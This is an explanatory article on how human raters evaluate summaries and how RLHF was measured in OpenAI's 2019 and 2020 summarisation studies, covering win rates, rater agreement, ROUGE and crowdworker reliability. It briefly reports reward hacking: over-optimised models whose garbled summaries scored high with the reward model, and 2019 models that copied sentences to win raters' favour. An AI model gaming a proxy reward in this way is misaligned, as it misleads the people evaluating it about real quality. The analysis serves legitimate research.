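# Human evaluation of summary quality and the measured gains from reinforcement learning from human feedback

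## What does it mean to say that people prefer a model's summaries?

Automatic summarisation is the task of turning a long text into a short one that keeps the main information. Most early systems were extractive, meaning that they copied sentences from the source. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) contrasts this with abstractive summarisation, in which a program writes its own sentences, as a person would. Language models, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, have made abstractive summarisation routine. They have also made summaries harder to grade. A copied sentence is at least grammatical, but a new one can misstate the source, and two good summaries of the same text may share hardly any words.

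Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a way of training a model on people's judgments of its output. Researchers ask people to compare pairs of summaries, fit a second model that predicts their choices, and then train the summariser to produce summaries that the second model predicts people will prefer. Most of the evidence that this works is the percentage of comparisons in which people judge the trained model's summary better than another summary. In the main example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at the AI company OpenAI applied the method to posts from the discussion site Reddit.

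### The texts

"TL;DR" stands for "too long; didn't read". It began as a complaint about long posts, but Reddit users then started adding it to their own posts, followed by a line or two of summary. In *TL;DR*, Völske, Potthast and colleagues (2017) used this habit to collect texts paired with summaries by the same person. They searched 286 million posts and 1.6 billion comments from 2006 to 2016 and extracted about 4 million pairs. They checked 1,000 of these at random and judged 95% to be correct.

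Many TL;DRs are still odd summaries. Völske and colleagues observed that people also use them to ask a question or pass a judgment. In one of their examples, a traveller describes the compact coffee kit he is putting together, but his TL;DR only asks which grinder fits inside an AeroPress and doesn't mention that he is travelling.

Stiennon and colleagues filtered the collection heavily. They kept only forums that a general reader could follow, removed duplicates and very long posts, and accepted only TL;DRs of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word, the unit of text a language model processes). This left 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships.

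The other collection comes from the news. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, gathered some 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail to test reading comprehension, not summarisation. Both publishers add a few bullet points to each article. The researchers blanked out a name in a bullet point and tested whether a program could fill it in using the article. Later researchers usually joined an article's bullet points into a single text and used that as its summary, as *Newsroom* (2018) describes. In the version that See and colleagues used, the average article has 781 tokens and the average summary 56. Hermann and colleagues stressed that the bullet points do not simply copy sentences from the article, but the analysis in *Newsroom* found a strong bias towards text extracted from the article.

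In both collections, the reference summary is the human-written text that comes with the source. Web editors and hurried Reddit users wrote these texts without aiming for the ideal summary that the term "reference" suggests.

### How the training works

Stiennon and colleagues started with a language model already trained to predict the next token in a large body of general text. They trained it further on Reddit posts to reproduce the posters' own TL;DRs, which produced the supervised baseline. Because this model learns by imitation, it learns from poor TL;DRs as well as good ones, and the training objective doesn't distinguish between a made-up fact and a harmless choice of synonym.

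OpenAI then hired raters to read a post with two summaries of it and choose the better one. A post and the summaries being judged make up one item. The researchers released 64,832 of these comparisons, with summaries by several versions of the model and by the Reddit authors.

The reward model takes in a post and a summary and outputs a single number, the summary's score. It learns to score summaries from the raters' choices. For each comparison, the logistic function, an S-shaped curve, converts the chosen summary's score minus the rejected summary's score into a probability that the rater would choose as she did. The loss, which training tries to minimize, is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the chosen summary scores one point higher than the other, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. The loss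 is large when the model is confidently wrong, and training pushes the scores of chosen summaries above those of rejected ones. Because the loss depends only on the difference between two scores, a score has no meaning by itself until a zero point is fixed. The researchers set the average score of the reference summaries to 0.

The last step, reinforcement learning, produces the RLHF model. The model starts as a copy of the supervised baseline. In each of a million rounds, it writes a summary, the reward model scores the whole text, and training shifts the model slightly towards summaries that score well. The researchers also subtracted a penalty for drift, which grows as a summary becomes more probable than it was under the supervised baseline.

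### Win rates, agreement and scores

In an invented example, a student writes on Reddit that she moved out of her flat two months ago, her landlord still has her deposit and no longer answers, and she is wondering about going to court. Her TL;DR is "My landlord has kept my deposit for two months." A model's summary is "Landlord won't return my deposit or answer me. Is small claims court worth it?" A rater, Ana, picks the model's summary, which counts as one win for the model.

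Suppose Ana judges ten posts in this way. She picks the model's summary six times and the author's three times, and once she cannot decide. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a rater prefers one system's summary to a stated opponent's, but its value depends on how researchers treat ties. Here the model's win rate is 67% if they drop the tie, 60% if they count it as a failure to win, and 65% if they count it as half a win. Any of these methods is acceptable as long as the researchers state which they used.

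A second rater, Ben, judges the same posts. On the nine where Ana had a preference, he also picks the model's summary six times, so his win rate is 67% too. But he prefers the author's version on mostly different posts, and he and Ana choose the same summary on only five of the nine, an agreement rate of 56%. Stiennon and colleagues compute agreement the same way, leaving out any comparison on which either judge was indifferent. Coin tosses would give 50%, so Ana and Ben agree only slightly more often than chance, which can't be seen from their identical win rates.

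Raters can also score each summary on its own, using a numbered scale called a Likert scale. In the 2020 study, the scale for overall quality runs from 1 (terrible) to 7 (excellent), with 4 meaning acceptable but with a lot of room for improvement. Ana might give the model's summary a 6 and the student's a 5, or she might give them a 3 and a 2. In a comparison, either case counts as one win for the model. A win rate therefore doesn't show how far apart two summaries were in quality, or whether either was good. A system could win nearly every comparison with mediocre summaries if its opponent's were worse. Likert scores do measure how good each summary is, but they also depend on the rater, since a strict rater may give a 5 to a summary that a generous rater would give a 6.

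### Judgments that train and judgments that test

Human judgment does two separate jobs in such a study. The comparisons that feed the reward model are a training signal: they decide what the RLHF model becomes. After training, raters compare the finished model's summaries with an opponent's, and those comparisons are the measurement. (Some later studies hand this second job to an AI judge, a language model prompted to choose between summaries.)

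An experiment by Stiennon and colleagues shows why researchers still need to ask people which summaries they prefer, even when a reward model already predicts the answers. They trained a series of models against an earlier version of their reward model, each optimised harder for a high score than the last, and had raters compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the raters' preferences fell below the prediction, and eventually higher predicted scores went with worse summaries. One heavily optimised model summarised a man's post about taking up gymnastics in a text that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Researchers who relied on the reward model's score would have counted that as progress. OpenAI, in its plain-language account of the study, calls the reward model "only a proxy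 for human preferences", which had been trained on a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries.

Fresh human judgments deal with this problem, but the raters who made the final comparisons came from the same workforce that supplied the training signal. If those raters share a taste, such as a liking for longer summaries, the model will learn it in training and then score higher for it in the test. Testing on posts the model has not seen does not help, because the taste is in the raters. A high win rate is good evidence that training gave these raters more of what they like, but it does not show whether what they like makes a summary good.

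### Why not count words?

Human judgment also takes a lot of time. The training comparisons in the 2020 study took raters thousands of hours. For years, researchers' standard method was much faster. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a software package, whose name stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, that counts the words, word pairs and longer sequences a machine's summary shares with human-written ones.

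In its simplest form, ROUGE is the share of the reference's words that reappear in the new summary, so it can score a false summary above one that a reader prefers. The student's TL;DR about her deposit has nine words. The false summary "My landlord has returned my deposit after two months" contains seven of them, while the model's summary, which Ana preferred, contains three. A more fundamental problem is that ROUGE treats the reference as the ideal, so a summary that improves on the reference can only lose points for the difference. OpenAI concedes that the references in both collections are not of the highest possible quality.

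Gains in ROUGE points could therefore be hard to interpret. See and colleagues reported that their system beat the previous best abstractive system on the news articles by at least 2 ROUGE points. But it scored slightly lower than a program that copies the first three sentences of the article (39.53 against 40.34 on the single-word version of ROUGE).

To compare ROUGE with their raters' judgments, Stiennon and colleagues took pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and measured how often a rater chose the one with the higher ROUGE score. The table compares the result with the agreement rates of some other judges. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B), the adjustable numbers inside a model.

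| Agreement with a rater's choice | Pairs from the 1.3B supervised baseline | Pairs from the 6.7B supervised baseline | Pairs from the 6.7B RLHF model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| The 6.7B reward model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Picking the longer summary | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% |

ROUGE matched raters' preferences between summaries from the supervised baselines about 57% of the time, roughly as often as always choosing the longer summary would. For summaries from the RLHF model, it matched them about 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

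Both summaries in each pair came from the same model, which makes the task hard. The researchers chose this design so that differences in quality between models would not affect the comparison. The raters also agreed less with each other on the RLHF model's summaries, so part of the fall in the ROUGE row must come from pairs that were closer in quality. (The 60.4% is imprecise, with a standard error of almost 6 points.) Still, the reward model matched raters' choices 62% of the time on those same summaries, so the pairs did differ in detectable ways that ROUGE did not capture.

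ROUGE also ranked whole systems incorrectly on the Reddit posts, not just different summaries by one model. The RLHF models scored slightly lower than the supervised baselines, although raters preferred them, so a researcher relying on ROUGE would have concluded that human feedback made the summaries a little worse. The measure still has some value. On the news articles, the RLHF models did better than supervised models with the same Reddit training, according to both ROUGE scores and raters' judgments.

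All of this treats the raters' choices as the standard and counts ROUGE as wrong where it differs from them. That is a reasonable way to define "better", since summaries are for people to read, but it makes every conclusion depend on the raters' judgments.

In the 2020 study, models of several sizes summarised Reddit posts, and raters compared each summary with the poster's own TL;DR. In the main results, raters preferred the summaries of a supervised baseline with 13 billion parameters (12 billion in OpenAI's own account) 43% of the time, and those of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues conclude that training on human feedback produces better summaries than supervised training does, even in a much smaller model, and better ones than the human-written references.

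## How did OpenAI's 2020 study run its evaluation, and what did it find?

The win rates of 61% and 43% came from raters whom OpenAI hired, trained and monitored throughout the project. OpenAI had reason to be careful because, it reports, raters in its previous attempt at learning from human feedback often gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average, which reduced the quality of the trained models.

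In the 2020 study, Stiennon and colleagues defined the task as producing summaries of fewer than 48 tokens that were as good as possible by their own judgment. They considered a summary good if it faithfully conveyed the post to somebody who would read only the summary. They could not judge tens of thousands of pairs of summaries on their own, so they hired people to do it, and most of the protocol was meant to make those people's judgments match the researchers' own.

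### Hiring and training

The researchers began by doing many comparisons themselves. They also hired a few raters, discussed disagreements with them, and drafted instructions for a larger group. They then recruited through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and through Scale and Lionbridge, two companies that supply people to label data. OpenAI says it used about 80 contractors in total and paid them by the hour. Paying per summary would have rewarded raters for skimming.

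New raters completed paid training on a shared set of items. For some items, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. To stay on, raters had to meet minimums for speed and for agreement with the researchers. The researchers kept good raters throughout the project and fired those who performed worst. They also answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and occasionally discussed disagreements with a rater on a video call.

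This was expensive, and one of the four peer reviewers complained that a close relationship with raters "cannot be a good contribution". The machine-learning conference NeurIPS published the reviewers' reports under the title *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020). The close relationship may be a weak claim to novelty, but it matters a great deal for interpreting the win rates because it determines whose preferences they measure.

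### One comparison, step by step

Stiennon and colleagues include one complete comparison record in the documentation of their released data. In the post, which comes from a legal advice forum, a driver in the Netherlands describes pulling out at a junction where the road markings gave the other car priority. The other car hit the driver's car near the back seat and pushed it two or three metres into a street light. The driver is convinced that the other man was speeding, which the man denies, and asks whether an investigation could establish the other car's speed.

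At first the rater sees none of this, only the two summaries. For each, she writes down what she takes it to mean, which the researchers call a naive interpretation. One summary came from an RLHF model trained partway through the project. It mentions "2-3m damage to my car", jammed doors and "driving way faster than usual", and ends with a request for information. The rater wrote, "Was the accident caused by driving fast." The other summary was the driver's own TL;DR, which mentions a suspicion that the other party was speeding and asks how to get an investigation. For that one she wrote, "Unclear what happened."

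The order matters because a person who has read the post fills gaps in a summary without noticing. She already knows who was speeding, so she may not see that the model's summary leaves it out. She also knows that two or three metres was the distance the car slid, and may read past the nonsense about "2-3m damage". Stiennon and colleagues found that the naive interpretations brought out ambiguities that raters might have missed had they read the post first. (Raters could edit their notes later, so the notes are not a pure record of first impressions.)

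Next the rater reads the post, compares the summaries, and rates on a nine-point scale how confident she is that one is better than the other. In this case she chose the driver's TL;DR and entered an 8. The researchers ignored confidence when they calculated agreement rates, but they used it to select reward models. For each rater, they estimated the confidence level above which her choices would match the researchers' own 80% of the time, and they tested candidate reward models only on choices above that level.

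The record of the Dutch accident is part of the training data. For the final evaluations, the researchers used a separate set of posts that they had not used to choose between versions of a model during training. This guards against choosing a version because it happens to do well on the test posts.

### The written criteria

The instructions described a good summary as a shorter text that has the essence of the original, serves the same purpose and conveys the same information. They then listed six things to consider:

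1. Essence: does the summary represent the post well?
2. Clarity: is it easy to read, with its ideas clearly expressed?
3. Accuracy: does it contain the same information as the post?
4. Purpose: does it do the same job as the post, such as asking for advice?
5. Concision: is it short and to the point?
6. Style: does it sound like the post?

The researchers told raters that they generally gave more weight to the criteria near the top of the list. They gave no formula for trading one criterion against another, and said that raters would learn this through practice and feedback. Raters therefore learned an unwritten part of the standard by finding out where they had differed from the researchers.

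The list could reasonably have a different order. Concision comes fifth, which seems low for a TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). Because essence comes first, a rater who can't decide between a fuller summary and a terser one has some reason to choose the fuller one, and OpenAI reports that its raters tended to prefer longer summaries. The company used different guidelines in its next summarisation project, which covered whole books. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) adopts quality-control techniques from the 2020 study, but its list of criteria begins with coverage, under which raters were to penalise the gratuitous inclusion of small details as well as the omission of important ones.

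### Checks on the raters

Usually only one rater judged each comparison, because the researchers wanted as many comparisons as possible for their money. To check individual judgments, they drew about 10 to 20% of each rater's questions from a pool that other raters also answered. They used these shared questions to calculate how often raters agreed, and showed raters some of the disagreements to help them improve. The researchers also occasionally did the task themselves and compared their answers with each rater's.

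Raters' standards might also have shifted over time, as new raters joined and experienced ones got used to the task. A model tested in a late batch might then have looked better than an earlier one only because the raters' preferences had changed. To detect this, Stiennon and colleagues had raters compare summaries from the supervised baseline with the reference summaries in most batches. If raters started choosing the baseline's summaries noticeably more or less often, their standards had probably shifted. The researchers found that the rate stayed roughly constant, within noise.

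That result is only partly reassuring. The check would reveal a shift in raters' preferences between the baseline and the references. But if raters gradually came to like dense summaries, which neither the baseline nor the Reddit users often wrote, their choices between those two could stay the same while the RLHF models gained.

### How often did the judges agree?

Stiennon and colleagues report several agreement rates, which cover different data. The table lists them with their standard errors, where available. A standard error measures how far a figure is likely to be off because the sample is limited. The true value lies within one standard error of the estimate about two-thirds of the time.

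| Comparisons | Rater with researcher | Rater with rater | Researcher with researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of summaries from the 1.3B supervised baseline | 77% ± 2 | 69% | 73% ± 4 |
| Training data for the reward model | 73% ± 3 | 72% | – |
| Headline evaluation on Reddit posts | 73% ± 3 | 73% ± 2 | – |

The 77% figure in the paper's main text covers only pairs from one small supervised model, which Stiennon and colleagues chose because the researchers had judged more pairs there than anywhere else. The corresponding figure for the evaluation that produced the win rates is 73%.

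Raters also agreed with the researchers four points more often than the researchers agreed with one another, but that gap is about the size of its standard error and could easily be chance. The more cautious reading is that a trained rater matched a researcher about as well as a second researcher did. The 69% agreement between raters is a little odd beside the 77% between raters and researchers, since all three figures in that row concern summaries from the same model. The researchers may have happened to judge easier pairs, or pairs that the better raters had also judged.

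Agreement varied widely around these averages. The least proficient raters agreed with the researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries by the same RLHF model. The most proficient raters agreed with them about 85% of the time on the easiest comparisons, which were between a supervised baseline's summary and the reference. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the time on the easiest. When they had discussed the comparisons together, they agreed about 95% of the time.

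When at least three raters had judged the same training comparison, their majority choice matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. Some of the disagreement was therefore noise in individual judgments, which combining several judgments reduces.

OpenAI got almost the same numbers on a different task a year later. For *WebGPT* (2021), a system that answers questions using a web browser, the researchers completed around 100 tasks that they also gave to every rater. Researchers and raters agreed 74% of the time, and raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. The calculation differed slightly because the researchers counted a neutral answer against a definite one as half an agreement, whereas the 2020 study left such cases out. Still, agreement in the low to mid 70s seems to be about what OpenAI could get from carefully trained raters on tasks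 of this kind.

In the earlier project, raters liked summaries that the researchers found mediocre. The agreement rates are decent evidence that OpenAI had fixed this problem. If the 2020 raters had shared a taste that the researchers lacked, they would have agreed with each other more than with the researchers. Both rates were 73% in the headline evaluation, and they were within a percentage point of each other in the training data. However, comparing the rates would not reveal a taste that raters and researchers had in common, and the raters' training was meant to produce one.

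### The win rates

For the final evaluation, the researchers sampled summaries from every model at temperature 0. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. At 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so it writes the same summary every time it gets the same post. The results therefore don't cover the variety of summaries each model could write at higher temperatures. The error bars in the paper's charts extend one standard error in each direction, which makes them about half as long as 95% intervals.

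| Model | Size | Win rate against the reference summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 13B | 43% |
| RLHF model | 1.3B | 61% |
| RLHF model | 6.7B | 70% |

A model that imitated Reddit users perfectly should win about half of its comparisons with them, because raters couldn't tell its summaries from theirs. The largest supervised baseline came fairly close to that level. Both RLHF models scored well above it, the larger one higher than the smaller. Adjusting for length lowers the 6.7B model's win rate from 70% to 65%, according to OpenAI. Even without that adjustment, raters preferred the Reddit user's own summary in about three out of ten comparisons.

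The claim that a 1.3B model trained with human feedback beats a supervised model ten times its size is based on the gap between 61% and 43%. These figures come from comparing each model's summaries with those written by Reddit users, not with the other model's. The 18-point gap is large compared with any of the standard errors above, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The number of judgments behind it is harder to find. One NeurIPS reviewer, who praised the human evaluation as careful and found the paper's claims convincing, could not work out how many judgments the researchers had collected in total and guessed at least 64,000 from one of the charts.

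*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) provides some outside support for the effect of size. It describes a reconstruction of the whole training process on the same Reddit posts, using Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI had used. The reconstructed models improved with size, and those with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed the 1.3B model that OpenAI had released. The team trained its models with four random seeds, or starting conditions, which makes a lucky training run a less likely explanation. The reconstruction shows that other people can make the method work, but because its win rates are based on judgments by GPT-3.5, a language model made by OpenAI, it can't confirm that human readers would prefer the summaries 61% or 70% of the time.

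### Scores on four scales

To find out what raters liked about the RLHF models' summaries, the researchers also had them score individual summaries on four 7-point Likert scales. Coherence measured how easy the summary was to understand on its own, accuracy measured whether its statements matched the source, and coverage measured how much of the important information it included. Overall quality took in these three and anything else the rater thought important. The researchers described what scores of 1, 4 and 7 meant on each scale and gave examples they had scored themselves.

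On the accuracy scale, raters could give a summary at most a 5 if it contained anything, however minor, that contradicted the source or was not in it. The overall scale had no such cap, so a summary with a small made-up detail could still get a high overall score.

A scored news summary that Stiennon and colleagues released with their data illustrates how raters applied the scales. The article is about the footballer Moussa Sissoko, who faces disciplinary action by his club, Newcastle United, after a dangerous tackle. The rater gave the reference summary, made from the Daily Mail's own bullet points, 5 for accuracy, 4 for coverage, 2 for coherence and 3 overall. She queried the statement that Newcastle were 13th in the league, which the article does not mention. She found a paraphrase of the coach's words misleading because he had been talking about the next matches, but the summary made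 it sound like a comment on the last one. She also complained that it did not properly introduce the teams, the match or the result. Readers of a newspaper's website presumably get much of that from the headline, but the rater was judging the bullet points as a text that had to make sense without it.

On the Reddit posts, the RLHF models scored higher than the supervised baselines on all four axes, and the biggest improvement was in coverage. Raters gave a perfect 7 for overall quality to 45% of the 6.7B RLHF model's summaries, compared with 20% of those from the supervised baseline of the same size and 23% of those written by the Reddit users.

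The raters thought 45% of the RLHF model's summaries were excellent, so the model did not win its comparisons merely because the TL;DRs were bad. They saw room for improvement in the other 55%, and OpenAI says the model still wrote inaccurate summaries. Longer summaries have the most obvious advantage in coverage, so the pattern of improvement is consistent with the raters' preference for length, but also with a real gain in choosing what to include.

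### From Reddit to the news

The researchers then gave the models news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail to summarise. The RLHF models had received human feedback only on Reddit posts and had no further training for this test. The articles are more than twice as long as the Reddit posts and very different in style, though the general text used in the models' initial training did include news articles.

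This time, raters scored each summary on the four axes instead of comparing summaries. The RLHF models' summaries had about half as many tokens as those by models trained on the news summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues judged the lengths too different for a direct comparison. They also changed the instructions slightly, asking raters to care less about whether the sentences flowed, because the reference summaries had started out as bullet points, and less about whether a summary matched the intent of the article.

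The RLHF models scored clearly higher than supervised models with the same Reddit training, and higher than models with only the initial training on general text. The 6.7B RLHF model did almost as well as a model of the same size that the researchers had fine-tuned on the news summaries themselves. With an adjustment for length, OpenAI reports, it scored higher than the reference summaries. (One reviewer pointed out that the first three sentences of the article, simply copied, scored higher than the model.)

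The NeurIPS reviewers disagreed about this result. One saw strong results and a sign that preferences might carry over to new material better than examples do. Another concluded that summarising news still required training on news. Both could cite the same near-tie as evidence. Supervised training on the same Reddit posts gave worse results, which is good evidence that human feedback taught the models something more general than how to write for Reddit. However, the model trained on news was still slightly ahead, which favours using it for a news site.

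However, OpenAI's own raters also scored the news summaries, so the models could have carried over either general summarising skill or a tendency to write what these raters like.

### Whose idea of a good summary?

As the researchers intended, raters ended up agreeing with them about as often as with each other, and the drift check showed no sign that standards had changed. Readers who trust the researchers' idea of a good summary can therefore treat the win rates as a fair measure of quality, with the noise that 73% agreement implies.

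The protocol did not test whether other readers share the researchers' idea of a good summary. The researchers wrote the criteria after reading many summaries themselves, and did not ask Reddit users what they want from a TL;DR. OpenAI acknowledges that its method trains a model towards a definition of good behaviour but does not supply the definition. It says that where people might disagree about the right behaviour, researchers' judgments are probably not an appropriate gold standard, and developers should involve the groups that the technology will affect. It also says that deciding what makes a good summary is "fairly straightforward".

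The agreement figures make that last remark debatable. Researchers who had defined the task together chose different summaries in about a quarter of their comparisons. After discussion they agreed about 95% of the time, for which there are two possible explanations. Perhaps they had each overlooked a wrong detail or an ambiguous phrase, and changed their minds when a colleague pointed it out. In that case, other careful readers would probably reach the same verdicts. Or perhaps they had real differences of taste and settled them by agreeing on a convention, for instance on how much detail is worth an extra line. That convention would be specific to the researchers and the raters who learned it from them.

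Both things probably happened, but the published rates do not show in what proportion. To find out, readers who had never seen the criteria or received feedback from OpenAI would have to judge the same summaries. The 2020 raters cannot be used for this, because the researchers chose them partly because they agreed with the researchers. A new rater who reasonably believed that a TL;DR should above all be short would have disagreed with the researchers more often during training and been less likely to stay on.

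## Does it matter who the raters are and how they are instructed?

OpenAI took so much trouble over its raters in 2020 because it had doubted the raters' judgements in its previous study. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used RLHF to train summarisers for Reddit posts and news articles. Raters preferred the models' summaries to the reference summaries on 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles, far above the 70% that the best model reached a year later. These win rates worried the researchers, who did not think the summaries deserved them.

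### Raters who liked copying

The labelling company Scale supplied the raters. Each rater saw a text with four summaries and picked the best one. The instructions for Reddit posts were only a few lines long. A good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that wasn't in the text. For news articles, the researchers added that quotations had to appear word for word in the article. They also gave Scale about 100 comparisons they had done themselves. Scale then handled quality control. The main models each learned from 60,000 of the raters' choices.

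For the final evaluation, three raters compared summaries of each of 1,024 posts or articles under the same instructions, and the summary most of them chose won. The table lists how often the RLHF model won against each opponent.

| Opponent | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Model with only its initial training on general text | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised baseline | 97% | 80% |
| RLHF model that started from the supervised baseline | 80% | 74% |
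| Reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text, copied | 45% | 40% |

The bottom row helps explain the others. The RLHF model lost more often than it won against a program that copies the first three sentences, and that program also beat the reference summaries on 97% of the posts and 89% of the articles. The model had learned to do much the same thing, copying whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on the news. Ziegler and colleagues call their models "smart copiers". The model was somewhat selective about where it copied from, and rarely began with the opening words of a post that started with "hi" or "hello".

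Nobody had told the raters to penalize copying, and sentences copied from the text are usually accurate. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, they judged 26 of the copying model's summaries accurate, but only 8 of the supervised baseline's. Raters who followed the instructions therefore had good reason to prefer the copying model to one that made things up.

This doesn't explain why raters also preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that the raters mostly checked whether sentences appeared in the source, which is easy and let them work quickly. The researchers inferred this from the results and did not observe the raters at work.

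The agreement rates fit their suspicion. On Reddit posts, two researchers picked the same summary 61% of the time, two raters 46% of the time, and a rater and a researcher 38% of the time. Guessing among the four summaries would give 25%. (These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 46% as the rate between researchers and raters, apparently by mistake.) Raters would agree with each other more than with researchers if they shared a taste that the researchers didn't, but the difference between 46% and 38% is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could be chance.

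Scale's quality control may not have helped with this problem. The company had a few trusted raters judge many items, kept those on which several of them agreed, and mixed these into the freelancers' work as hidden tests. Freelancers who did badly on the tests lost access to the task. The tests should catch people who click at random, but if the trusted raters themselves favoured copied sentences, freelancers who did the same would have been more likely to pass. Scale sometimes compared answers with the researchers' own, but only on a few items. The work also had to be fast, because the researchers were retraining the reward model on new choices while the summariser was still learning. By the time Scale identified a poor rater, some of that person's choices might already have been used in training.

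### What else changed in 2020

For the next study, the researchers trained the raters themselves, gave them longer instructions, and had them choose between two summaries instead of four. They also collected the choices in large batches, which left time to check them. Several other things had changed too, so the new procedure may not account for all of the improvement in the summaries.

The 2019 model had 774 million parameters, while the 2020 models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion. The 2019 summaries were 55 to 75 tokens long, and those from 2020 had to be under 48. The researchers also filtered the Reddit reference summaries much more heavily in 2020, so the models were compared against a different set of references.

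The starting point of the training changed as well. The main 2019 model went straight from general text to reinforcement learning, whereas the 2020 models first learned to imitate reference summaries. Ziegler and colleagues had also tried the second route, and that model copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on the news. The researchers could therefore have got far less copying in 2020 without changing anything about the raters. (The 2019 raters preferred the model that copied more, as the third row of the table shows.)

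The program that copies three sentences is a somewhat better comparison because it involves no trained model. The 2019 raters overwhelmingly preferred its Reddit summaries to the references. Stiennon and colleagues report that simple copying did poorly on Reddit with the 2020 raters. Larger models can't explain that reversal, although the better references might explain some of it. On the news articles, even the carefully trained raters of 2020 preferred the first three sentences to the reference summaries, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked by hand. News articles tend to begin with their main points, so a preference for copied sentences is not always a sign of careless rating.

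The new instructions and training probably made a difference, but the two studies can't show how large it was. Measuring it would require different raters to judge the same summaries.

### Experts and crowdworkers

Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, compared expert and non-expert ratings of eight systems from a 2009 evaluation at the Text Analysis Conference. Each system had to summarise 44 sets of ten news articles in 100 words per set, and experts had scored the summaries from 1 to 10. Gillick and Liu had two people score each summary on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They paid seven cents per score, and the total cost was $55.

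One of the eight systems copied the opening of the most recent article and ignored the other nine. The experts gave it the highest score for language, 6.70, but only 3.64 for overall quality, which put it sixth. The crowdworkers also liked its language best, but they gave it the highest overall score too, 7.06, just ahead of the experts' favourite at 7.03. Gillick and Liu conclude that readability either matters more to amateurs or is easier for them to recognise. As in OpenAI's 2019 study, the raters rewarded well-formed sentences copied from the source.

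The crowdworkers' scores were also much noisier. On average, two crowdworkers scoring the same summary differed by 2.4 points. Differences between raters accounted for 44% of the variation in the crowdworkers' overall scores, and differences between systems for only 5%. Among the experts, the figures were 28% and 13%. Some systems had submitted identical summaries, and even an expert who scored the same text twice gave it the same overall score only 53% of the time.

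The crowdworkers read two reference summaries instead of the ten articles, which may explain part of the difference between the two groups. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about asking untrained raters for a single overall judgment, which is what most win rates are based on.

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested whether training helps crowdworkers with a different task, telling human writing from machine writing. In the study, 780 people each judged five stories, news articles or recipes. They were right 57.9% of the time when the machine writing came from GPT-2, an older language model, and 49.9% of the time, the same as guessing, when it came from its successor GPT-3. Their explanations dealt with form, such as spelling and tone, almost twice as often as with content, and different people cited the same feature as evidence for opposite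 conclusions.

The researchers then gave 1,170 new crowdworkers one of three short trainings: extra instructions, three practice texts with the answers explained, or three pairs of human and machine texts. The practice texts worked best, but accuracy rose only to 55%, and the improvement was not statistically significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. Recognising a machine's writing is a different skill from judging a summary, so these results are weak evidence of how well crowdworkers would judge summaries. But they suggest that a paragraph of advice or a few examples, which is far less than OpenAI's 2020 raters received, won't make a casual reader careful.

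Seeing a good example next to the text may help more. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, found that crowdworkers judged machine-written text better when they saw human-written text beside it, because they could calibrate their ratings. Raters have such an example when they compare a summary with a reference summary, but not when they give a single summary a Likert score. Karpinska and colleagues also surveyed 45 papers on generating stories, poems and similar text, and found that the vast majority left out crucial details of their Mechanical Turk tasks, so readers can't judge how far to trust the ratings.

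Experienced raters also often disagree about which summary is best. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) worked with six in-house raters at Google who had judged summaries for at least six months and earned a daily rate, so they had no reason to rush. The raters chose the best of five summaries for each of 500 documents. Their average agreement was 0.59 on the kappa scale, where 0 means agreement at the level of chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement between individual pairs of raters ranged from 0.34 to 0.74.

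### How can raters disagree while the ranking stays the same?

Experts and crowdworkers may rank systems the same way even if they choose different summaries. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, shows why, though it analyzes chatbot answers rather than summaries. It uses MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers by six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison.

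The two raters in a pool often disagreed, so Jha concentrated on the 2,885 items where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. On 9.2% of these, the experts and the crowdworkers chose different winners. Across the whole dataset, the figure ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how one settles split votes. Yet the experts' and the crowdworkers' verdicts put the six models in the same order.

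Crowdworkers and experts can disagree on many individual comparisons and still give a model similar win rates, because opposite verdicts partly cancel out. Suppose a model takes part in 1,000 comparisons, and the two groups pick opposite winners in 92 of them. If the crowdworkers favour this model in 50 of the 92 and the experts favour it in the other 42, the net difference is 8 comparisons, so its win rate is only 0.8 points higher with crowdworkers. If the crowdworkers favoured it in all 92, the difference would be 9.2 points.

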